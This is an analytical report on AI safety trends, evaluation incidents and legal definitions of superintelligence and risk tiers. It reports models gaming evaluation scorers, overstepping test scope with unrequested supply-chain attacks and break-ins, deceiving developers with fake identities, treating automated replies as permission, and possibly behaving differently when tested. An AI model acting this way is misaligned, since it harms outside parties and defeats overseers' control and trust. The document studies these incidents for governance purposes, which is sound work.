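The studies of networks, persuasion and laboratory work each cover one kind of harm. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked more generally whether safety improves or worsens as models become more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their rankings on various safety tests. The correlation can range from 100%, where the more capable model is always the safer one, to −100%, where it never is.

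Many safety tests turned out to measure largely capability. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests whether a model gives answers people prefer, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% between two capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". On other tests, the more capable models did worse. They had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and they were more sycophantic, more often repeating the answer the user seemed to want.

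Whether safety rises or falls with capability therefore depends on which kind of safety a researcher measures. These results are dated, because the 26 models were far weaker than those of 2026 and the tests mostly scored written answers. Several of the models also came from the same families, so the study contains fewer than 26 independent comparisons.

No study appears to have repeated this exercise across dozens of recent models acting as agents. The closest is AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It found abilities rising in every field it covered, with success on apprentice-level security tasks going from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. It didn't find a matching rise in harmful behaviour. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI saw early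 signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

### Harm that nobody requested

By July 2026, every model AISI had tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as reaching the goal through an action that was prohibited or outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Two companies trained these models in different ways, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

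Comparing OpenAI models with one another is more useful. In September 2026, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in a simulated security test, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and its targets were outside the test's scope. Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI made the limits in the instructions clearer.

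These figures count completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. Suppose Astra and Sol had each tried in 30% of runs. Success rates of 97% for Astra and 21% for Sol would then produce the published figures, and the whole difference would come from ability. AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, so behaviour probably explains part of the difference too. But the comparison doesn't separate how much more inclined Astra was to attack from how much more able it was to succeed.

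OpenAI's own tests of the same two models had the opposite result. OpenAI says that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another of OpenAI's results, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

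| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the hardened range | Never | 11 of 11 completed runs | AISI |
| Completed an unrequested attack in simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | AISI |
| Asked permission before attacking | Never | Often | AISI |
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% | OpenAI |

OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model behaves better, but its claim has some outside support. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research saw Astra falsify data much less often than Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be right. AISI used earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure in security work, while OpenAI's browsing and office tests covered more everyday situations. A model could improve in most situations and get worse in a few, and those few might matter more if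 they are where it can do the most damage.

Astra's requests for permission are hard to interpret. It often got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Asking seems safer, but it offers no protection if the model attacks without a real answer.

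All behavioural tests also have the problem that a model may notice it is being tested. AISI names this as the main limitation of its simulation. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nothing is at stake, or might behave better because someone is watching. Futurum adds that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than Sol did, which makes it harder for a tester to tell what the model thought it was doing.

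### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Two employees of METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

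Redwood researcher Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated on an unauthorised message board. They coordinated for days on ways to make the test's scorer accept cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack.

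The agents' apparent motive is relevant to the argument about power that Bales and others discuss. According to METR's reconstruction, as noze reports it, the agents broke into another company's systems to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to do well on a test, and unauthorized access was useful for that, so they didn't need a long-term ambition to seek it. But the incident is weaker evidence that capable systems will resist correction, because an agent can seek access without trying to stop people from switching it off.

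Later that month AISI had an incident of its own. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Based on AISI's figures, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the difference between the models is less informative than it looks. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no real-world harm.

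Poorly designed tests contributed to several of these incidents. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI accepts its design choices and settings partly enabled the behaviour, and that errors sometimes led agents to wrongly believe there was no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do with their internet access. In another case from July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation after a mistake left a test environment connected to the open internet.

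If a model attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise, most of the fault lies with whoever set up the exercise. The setup only partly explains AISI's case, in which the agent tried to deceive real people though AISI had never told it to. The test's flaws gave the agent a reason to look for another route and the means to reach outsiders, but they don't explain why it tried deception.

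Incidents of this kind prove that a behaviour is possible, but they can't show how its frequency changes with capability, because developers and testers give their most capable models the hardest tasks, the longest runs and the most freedom. A weaker model with the same opportunity might have behaved better, or it might have tried the same things and failed without anyone noticing.

### Safeguards and who can remove them

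Most results on ability come from models with their safeguards off, but the public usually gets a version with safeguards, and those have improved. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British government's technology department (DSIT), says that the institute's experts needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a model of a later generation. It describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

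This could mean that a more capable model is safer in practice than its predecessor. But nobody can convert hours of expert effort into a probability of misuse. Requiring forty times the effort might deter nearly all casual attackers but hardly any determined ones. AISI also warned in its report on Astra that isolating and monitoring models may become less reliable as the models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

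Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When a developer publishes the trained network itself, as with open-weight models, anyone can download it and run it without outside filters. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. An ability that a company guards today may therefore be available without safeguards within a year. Developers could try to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training could undo it.

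## Definitions of strong and superintelligent AI in bills and research

A law that puts strong or superintelligent AI in a high-risk class has to define it precisely enough for a court or regulator to decide whether a system qualifies. Ordinary usage doesn't help much. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as theoretical AI that would surpass AGI, which it also calls theoretical. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Trump told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. In U.S. government documents, the term may therefore now include ordinary AI systems such as spam filters.

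A usable definition has to state which people the system is compared with, on how many tasks, and whether anything besides performance, such as autonomy, counts. Researchers and legislators have answered these questions differently.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid that rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing it compares a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. For generality, the grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

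| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
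| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The examples date from September 2023, so the empty cells show what AI had not achieved by then. The grid's structure is more useful than its examples because it separates performance from generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has the same performance level as a superintelligence but is in the column for narrow systems. A legislator using the grid could put general systems at level 5 in the highest regulatory tier without including AlphaFold.

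Strong AI corresponds roughly to level 2 in the general column, which Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. They consider this level the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI. But OpenAI's charter uses the term only for highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues think that definition fits level 4 better, so two definitions of AGI can be two levels apart.

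A system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, and it can do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the ChatGPT of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things at the Emerging level, so they rated it Emerging overall. They don't specify which tasks count or what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either. They also argue that any test of AGI must keep growing as testers think of new tasks. A growing test makes sense for research, but a developer who could be punished for building a level 5 system would want to know which tasks count before training begins.

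The two columns also don't account for partial generality. Suppose a model is at expert level in programming, mathematics and network security, and poor at everything else. It does far more than one small family of tasks, but three fields are hardly a wide range. A court would have to choose a column, and the grid provides no rule for choosing.

Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, even if most users get less out of it. They considered the image generator DALL-E 2 an Expert system, although it might only be Competent in practice because many people couldn't write the instructions needed to get its best pictures. A law should probably also rate what a system can do, because otherwise a developer could lower a model's tier by giving it a clumsy interface.

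Higher levels on the grid don't necessarily increase every kind of risk. Morris and colleagues expect an Expert AGI to displace more workers than a weaker AGI but to make fewer mistakes. They think the most extreme risks would probably emerge at levels 4 and 5.

### A definition from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To decide what that involves, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, in which psychologists divide human intelligence into broad abilities based on decades of test results. They test ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each is worth up to 10 points, and an AI that scored the full 100 would be AGI.

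Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 57%. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories. A developer can partly hide that weakness by giving the model a very long text to reread each time, but they treat this as a workaround.

A fixed list of abilities is more useful to a regulator than the open-ended list behind the grid. But the score can't distinguish strong AI from superintelligence. A model that outperforms every living mathematician gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that matches a well-educated adult, so both kinds of AI would score 100%. Scores below 100% are also a poor guide to danger. A model could surpass all humans in nine of the ten abilities, have no long-term memory, and score 90%. It wouldn't be AGI, but a regulator would still have good reason to worry about it.

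### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Its text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals. The bill, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of the following:

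- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially change or improve itself, without human help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

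The definition leaves out some AI that most people would call superintelligent, because a system must meet all three conditions. A system that answered any scientific question better than every human expert, but took no further action, would be at level 5 on the grid and still fail the bill's condition on autonomy. The definition also covers some strong AI that is only as good as people, because it uses the word "match", provided that the AI is also autonomous and might modify itself.

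The condition on self-modification is the vaguest. It requires only that the AI can enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" for changes that "could plausibly" escape control. Read literally, this might cover any model that can write code and start a training run. A court could read the words about unprecedented risks as only a description of what the drafters fear, which would exclude no systems, or as a separate requirement that narrows the condition. Under the second reading, a regulator would have to prove that each system is dangerous before classifying it, which defeats the purpose of a risk tier.

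The vague definition of "artificial superintelligence" does little harm in this bill because it doesn't determine developers' duties, which apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The definition affects only what the Department of Energy must study, such as whether the systems it tests could reach superintelligence and what the government might do if that seemed likely. The vagueness would be a much bigger problem if another legislator copied the definition into a ban.

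### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences for some violations. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Both bills are in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they face long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

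Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, covered AI that either had, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could "plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

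A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the systems to be banned as those that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. The summary's definition would have banned a system exactly as capable as people, but the release's definition would have allowed it unless it had one of the other dangerous abilities the release mentions, such as subverting a shutdown command.

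When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, they described a narrower definition. According to their new release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Matching human performance is no longer enough, and "most domains" replaces "a broad range". The new definition also drops the word "undermining", which matters because a program that writes effective political disinformation arguably undermines a government without coming close to overthrowing it. The Standard and the Los Angeles Times also describe the introduced definition as AI that exceeds human ability.

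The release omits the phrase about easy modification, but the bill may still contain it, because a press release can leave out qualifications that the legal text keeps. The words "plan and execute" are also missing from the release of 23 September but may be in the bill. The Los Angeles Times and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) both describe AI that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of control. Without those words, the ban might cover a narrow tool that only designs lethal viruses, which the words would probably exclude because it can't plan or carry out an attack.

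The Sanders–Casar bill joins its two conditions with "or", so the second condition widens the definition, whereas each added condition in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 narrows it. The system that answers scientific questions falls outside S. 2938 but would be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill, because it exceeds people in most domains and the bill doesn't also require it to be autonomous.

Nobody can test directly whether an AI could disempower humanity. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into networks or persuading officials, and experts would disagree about how many of those would be enough to overthrow a government. The comparison with human performance is also vague, but testers can run it without endangering anyone.

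The introduced bill would separately ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Common Dreams reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Hawley and Blumenthal treat self-modification as one of three features that a superintelligence must combine, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill that feature alone could be enough to make a system illegal.

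### Which humans, how many domains, and how easy a modification

Both bills compare AI with "human" performance without specifying which humans, and the choice can determine whether a system meets the definition. Hardly anyone can translate a contract from Finnish into Korean, so a mediocre translation program far exceeds the average person at it, though it may still be worse than every professional translator of that pair. Most specialised work is like this, because most people have never learned it. If the comparison is with the average adult, a model could exceed human performance in most domains by being passable at everything. The grid avoids this by comparing a system only with people who have the skill.

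Comparing AI with the best humans creates the opposite problem. An AI might equal an average lawyer, doctor and engineer, and work a hundred times faster, without surpassing the best in any of those professions. It could change the economy and perhaps help people do great harm, but a law covering only AI that outperforms the best humans would not apply to it. The bills also leave courts to decide whether speed and cost count as part of "cognitive performance."

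The number of domains depends on how a regulator divides up human thought. Suppose it lists 200 tasks in ten domains, with 60 tasks each in language and programming and ten in each of the other eight. A model that matches people on every language and programming task but fails everything else has mastered 60% of the tasks but only 20% of the domains. It would meet the condition on performance in S. 2938, which refers to "most domains or tasks". It wouldn't qualify under the Sanders–Casar wording of 23 September, which refers only to "most domains", even if it exceeded people at all 120 tasks. Whoever writes the list therefore strongly influences what the law covers.

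The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" stops a company from avoiding the definition by selling a model that falls just short of it and letting customers add what is missing. But modifications range from rewording an instruction, which takes seconds, to further training, which takes data and skill. A modification may be easy for a developer with a large computing centre but impossible for a hobbyist. If the model's weights are public, anyone can try to modify it, and someone could find an easy method a year after release. The model would then meet the legal definition of superintelligence even though its developer had not changed it.

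In S. 2938, the phrase about easy modification also weakens the condition on autonomy. Tools and a short program that keeps feeding a model its own output can turn a system that answers single questions into an agent. If that counts as an easy modification, the scientific question-answerer might meet the condition, as long as it could work effectively as an agent.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

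OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the claim means little without a definition of AGI. The judgements in this table are rough because nobody has tested Astra on most of what the definitions cover.

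| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Possibly | Whether it equals the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence, Morris and colleagues | Almost certainly not | It would have to outperform every human on most tasks |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Whether it can store lasting memories |
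| Superintelligence, S. 2938 | Arguable | How it handles broad objectives, and how a court reads the condition on self-modification |
| Superintelligence, Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September | Probably | What counts as "a broad range" |
| Superintelligence, Sanders–Casar release of 23 September | Arguable | Whether the comparison is with average people or with experts |
| Precursor to superintelligence, Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Probably | Whether deception during a test is enough |

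The summary of 3 September contains the clearest evidence that Astra can perform a broad range of tasks. General models before Astra had beaten biologists with PhDs on written questions and elite debaters at changing people's minds. Astra presumably does at least as well, and it also took over AISI's hardened network in every run that wasn't cut short. With translation, programming and drafting included, the range is broad on any natural reading.

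The same evidence places Astra well below superintelligence on the grid. Even in network security, where Astra is unusually strong, it did not solve most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra can score at most 90% unless OpenAI has solved the problem of long-term memory.

S. 2938 is harder to apply. The network attacks show that Astra can pursue a goal through many steps without help, but that goal was specific and the network was closed, whereas the bill refers to broad objectives in open-ended environments. An official who wanted to classify Astra as superintelligent could cite Brockman on human-level performance and the bill's repeated use of "could" in describing self-modification. A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that a marketing claim isn't a measurement and that Astra has never rewritten itself to escape control. A judge would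 find very little in the bill's text to settle the dispute.

Astra's deception is better documented than its general intelligence. In AISI's simulated security test, it created fake identities to deceive software developers, though nobody had asked it to. If any one precursor characteristic is enough, Astra could be illegal under the introduced bill whether or not it is a superintelligence.

### Whether the ban would cover existing AI

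One objection to the 3 September wording is that a superintelligence ban based on it would also cover human-level AI, and probably products already on sale. Many people who would support a ban on machines far beyond human ability wouldn't support a ban on a good general assistant, but under this definition they could end up supporting both.

The sponsors' public explanations suggest they meant something narrower. Axios quotes Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Casar, quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, spoke of AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. If loss of control is necessary, Astra isn't a superintelligence, since OpenAI can still switch it off. But in every version of the definition the sponsors have published, performance above a certain level is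 enough, even if the system obeys every command. A court would begin with the statute's text and might give the interviews little weight.

Casar also told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. This addresses a worry about the temporary pause on advanced development, but doesn't settle which systems the permanent ban would cover. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is a better answer, because systems that only equal people would no longer meet the bill's comparison with human performance. The change helps Astra less, since Astra already exceeds most people at many things and the ban on precursors doesn't depend on a comparison with people.

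Legislators still have a serious reason to draw the line early. If a system counts as a superintelligence only once people can't turn it off, the ban applies when nobody can enforce it. A legislator who wants to prevent such a system has to prohibit something weaker that comes before it, and AI that can do most human work, including AI research, is a plausible candidate. Some people inside the industry would accept a ban that also covers a few harmless systems, because they think the danger is so great. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, as saying that on the current path the most likely outcome is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

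Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't specifically criticize the definition.

An early threshold is easier to defend if the law describes it openly. A bill could ban AI that exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of trained professionals in at least eight of ten listed domains, and call it "advanced general AI" instead of "superintelligence". This would make clear to voters what they were banning and to developers what to measure, though a developer could also use the published list to decide which tests its model should fail to avoid the ban.

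## Tiers built on autonomy, generality and intelligence

A law can regulate highly capable AI without defining superintelligence. It can name a few traits that make AI harder to control and impose heavier duties on systems that have more of them. The fullest proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025). Aguirre, who is affiliated with the institute, published a slightly different version a month later in *Keep the Future Human*.

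In both versions, AGI stands for "autonomous general intelligence". The institute argues that AI becomes riskier and less predictable as it combines more of the three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence), and that only humans currently have all three. An AI with all three could do roughly what a person can, but its owner could also copy it and run it faster.

### Three tests and five tiers

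An official would mark each system strong or weak on each trait:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots pass this test, and GPT-4 fails it.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes, and self-driving cars and AlphaFold fail.
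- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 pass, and GPT-4 and Siri fail.

The number of strong marks determines the tier, except at the top, where only compute counts.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong traits | None | None |
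| RT1 | One | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| RT2 | Two | Register with the national authority | Get approval for an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| RT3 | All three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Prove mathematically that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
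| RT4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift the cap on compute. The country where the developer is based would impose the training duties, and every country where people can use the system would impose the deployment duties. A company that offered an RT2 system in 40 countries would therefore need 40 approvals.

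Aguirre's version is more flexible. In RT1, the deployment duty depends on "risk and use". In RT3, the developer submits a safety case instead of a mathematical proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. His test of autonomy also covers any system that people "can easily" make autonomous.

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would also change liability law straight away. Developers of systems with all three traits would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable.

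### Which tier real systems fall into

The institute places AlphaFold in RT1 because it has only one strong trait. It is superhuman at its task but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-3 is also in RT1, because it was very general but inaccurate and bad at reasoning. The institute places o3 in RT2 because it was both general and able to answer science questions at PhD level.

A long-running agent from 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would be in RT3. Astra's attacks on AISI's hardened network showed strong autonomy, it is at least as general as GPT-4, and it presumably passes any test of expertise that o3 passed. OpenAI would have needed a government's approval before training it and a mathematical proof before releasing it. If the training took more than 10^27 FLOP, Astra would be in RT4 and illegal.

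The institute's test only requires that a system can work without "significant" oversight, so a system could meet it without being fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales of autonomy, states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. OpenAI could still object that Astra has human supervisors. The test doesn't specify how much oversight is significant, so a company could argue that a daily summary for a human manager counts.

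MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without knowing their rules in advance. The institute names it as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. It doesn't say which tier MuZero belongs in, but a system with two strong traits falls in RT2. DeepMind would therefore have to register MuZero and quantify its risk of major harm, as OpenAI would for o3, even though MuZero can only make moves in games.

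A literal reading of the autonomy test could even put MuZero in RT3. A game of Go can take more than 200 moves, and MuZero plays them all without human help, which sounds like a many-step task. DeepMind would then have to prove that MuZero will never resist being turned off. But DeepMind could argue that MuZero isn't general, because the learning method works for many games but each trained copy plays only one. MuZero could therefore end up in any of three tiers, depending on how an official interprets the autonomy and generality tests.

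The limit on computing speed can also move a system between tiers. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each question in a set of visual puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To match human speed, o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP per second, which is at the RT4 limit. OpenAI could bring o3 from RT2 to the edge of prohibition by running it faster.

### What the count leaves out

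Aguirre describes capability levels as points on continuous spectra, but his tiers turn each trait into a yes or no. Suppose officials could score every trait from 0 to 100 and called 70 strong. A system that scored 69 on all three would fall in RT0, which imposes no duties, while one that scored 70 on one trait and zero on the others would need a safety audit, although it is almost certainly less dangerous. A system that barely matches experts also gets the same rating as one that far surpasses them, so only the compute limit separates an ordinary AGI from a superintelligence.

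The count also gives the three traits equal weight. A trading bot that trades as well as a human expert is autonomous and intelligent, so it joins o3 and MuZero in RT2, though the three systems pose different risks. The bot could lose a great deal of money in a few seconds, o3 could help someone commit a crime, and a mistake by MuZero would affect only a game. Equal weights do spare regulators from arguing about how much each trait should count, and they let developers predict which tier a system will fall into.

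A larger problem is that the traits aren't independent. Aguirre himself warns that raising one a lot tends to raise the others. He thinks it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that people can't easily turn into an autonomous one. Under his wording, most models like o3 would then belong in RT3. OpenAI had already built Deep Research, an agent that carries out long research tasks online, on a version of o3. Developers might avoid this by limiting a model's ability to plan, or by training it to avoid questions about what to do, but both would make the model less useful.

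None of the triggers depends on what a system is for or how many people use it. A program that scores welfare claims would probably be in RT0, and o3 would be in RT2 whether ten chemists or a hundred million members of the public used it. The duties partly make up for this. A company can't estimate the risk of major harm from an RT2 system without considering who will use it, so use and reach affect whether the system gets approval, though not its tier. They have no effect in RT0, where no one has to assess anything.

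### Whether a developer could supply the proof

The Future of Life Institute requires formal verification for RT3. This means writing down exactly what a program must do and proving that it will do so for every possible input. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs that somebody tries. With a proof, a regulator would only have to check that the proof is valid and that it proves the right thing, without having to trust the developer or understand how the system works.

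Nobody appears able to supply such a proof for a large neural network today. Researchers have proved limited properties of much smaller networks, such as that slightly altering a particular image won't change the label a network gives it. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the method worked for "quite short programs and simple properties". He hoped that AI would learn to write proofs about much longer programs and perhaps about AI itself, but called this very ambitious.

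Better proof-writing would solve only part of the problem, because somebody must first state the property to be proved in mathematical terms. "The power goes off when an operator presses this button" is fairly easy to state, but "the system will never resist being turned off" is much harder, because an AI might resist by copying itself to another computer, hiding a fault or persuading the operator to wait. An engineer might verify the switch and the software around the model, which would be valuable but would prove nothing about what the model might say to the operator.

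Until someone can produce the proof, the institute's RT3 is in practice a ban on deployment. Supporters may welcome this, since they don't want anyone to build AGI before people can control it. But a company could get approval to train an RT3 system and then have no legal way to release it. Aguirre's safety case avoids this because it allows weaker evidence, but the regulator then has the difficult job of deciding how much evidence is enough.

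### Tiers set by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes tiers for AI systems based on the likelihood and severity of harm, as in the nuclear and aviation industries. In its example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

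These judgements are consistent if, say, the serious harm is 50 times as bad as the minor one and society accepts an expected harm of up to 0.9 minor harms. The first two risks then amount to 0.85 and 0.5, below the limit, and the other two to 0.95 and 2.5, above it.

This approach would put MuZero in a low tier, because a program that can only play games has almost no expected harm, however well it plays. It also takes users and safeguards into account, so a developer could move a system to a lower tier by making it safer. Under the institute's count, a safer o3 would still be in RT2. Caputo and colleagues make an exception for safeguards that attackers can remove or get around, as they currently can. An extremely capable system may then belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer does.

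The difficulty is estimating the harm. Caputo and colleagues think this is feasible in cybersecurity, where companies and governments already record attacks and minor harms will probably come before major ones. Where nobody can make a useful estimate, they would base the tiers on how fully a harmful scenario has happened, with the top tier for one that has happened in full and a lower tier for one that has happened in part. They would use capability tiers only as a last resort, where scenarios don't work either, although they expect capability tests to remain the starting point for estimating risk.

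They would also add a safety buffer to each estimate, in proportion to the possible error. Suppose a tier starts at a 1% chance of serious harm, and a developer estimates 0.6% but could be wrong by a factor of two. The true figure could be 1.2%, so the system goes into the higher tier. For loss of control over AI, experts might easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. A buffer that large would put nearly every advanced system in the top tier, which is close to treating advanced AI as high-risk by default. Basing the tiers on expected harm therefore makes the most difference where people can measure harm reasonably well.

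A system's tier could also change over time. Caputo and colleagues would have developers forecast it before training, check it during and after training, and reassess it after release if the system gains new abilities or the threats change. For example, if someone discovered a new way around a model's safeguards, the model's expected harm would rise without any change in its capabilities or in the institute's count.

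### Graded profiles of agents
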